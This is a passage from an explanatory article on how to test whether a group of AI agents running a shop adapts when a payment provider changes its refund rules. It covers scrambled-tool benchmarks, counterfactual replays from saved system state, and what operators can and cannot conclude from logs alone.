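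The "new" situation may already be familiar to the model. Payment limits are common, and a current model has probably read about many of them, so it could name the right cause after one complaint. The group would then meet the update condition with very little evidence. That would be fine for the shop, but it wouldn't show much about how the group would handle an unfamiliar problem. *ScrambleToolBench* avoids this by scrambling the names of tools, so agents have to find out by trial what each one does. The shop could use an arbitrary rule, such as having the provider reject refunds for order numbers ending in 7. Real providers are unlikely to do that, so a group could fail this version and still cope well in practice. Running both versions would show how much the group relies on the problem being familiar.

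If a team fails, the shop will want to know whether the agents couldn't find the problem or couldn't solve it. Singh and colleagues added a version in which they told the agents what had changed but not what to do about it. This recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. Without being told, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% and Grok in only 47%. The shop could run a similar version by adding just one sentence to the agents' instructions.

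The shop can do much less in the live system, because it can't let real refunds fail for an experiment and lasting changes are rare. Old claims only partly solve this, because they don't record how the bank would have responded to a transfer that nobody made. But the shop can save the state of the whole group every night. If the provider then changes something, it can start copies of the group from the previous night's save and run the other arms in simulation, using a change that really happened.

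### What logs alone can support

Most operators have only logs, and it is easier to rule out adaptation from logs than to establish it. If the agents started using bank transfers on Monday and no agent saw a complaint or the word "declined" until Wednesday, neither can have caused the switch. If the operator's account added the routing rule, the agents didn't devise it. And if the same mistake recurs a month after the agents wrote a lesson about it, that is reason to doubt the lesson carried over.

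Logs can also show that the right information reached the right agent, which agent passed it on, and how long each step took. These records are real evidence for the cue condition and some evidence for the team-level condition. They are weaker evidence for dependence, because agents don't always act on what they have read.

An event that looks important in a log may have made no difference. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tested this on agents that search for documents by deleting one document from the results at one step of a recorded search and letting the agent continue, with everything before that step unchanged. A document's usefulness by the standard measure did not predict how much its removal mattered. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes an extension to groups, in which researchers keep the history up to a decision, replace one agent's messages with others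 and follow the consequences. Both methods start from a log but also need a system that can be run again.

The benefit condition is the hardest to judge from logs, because they don't show how the group would have done without its new behaviour. To estimate that, the shop would need another group that faced the provider's limit and didn't reorganise, and it would still have to check whether the two groups differed in some other way. A group that hasn't faced the limit can't provide this comparison. Suppose the provider introduces its limit in Spain a month before Portugal, and the shop has a separate group of agents for each country. The Portuguese results give a rough idea of what the month would have been like without the limit, but not of how the Spanish group would have done under the limit with its old methods.
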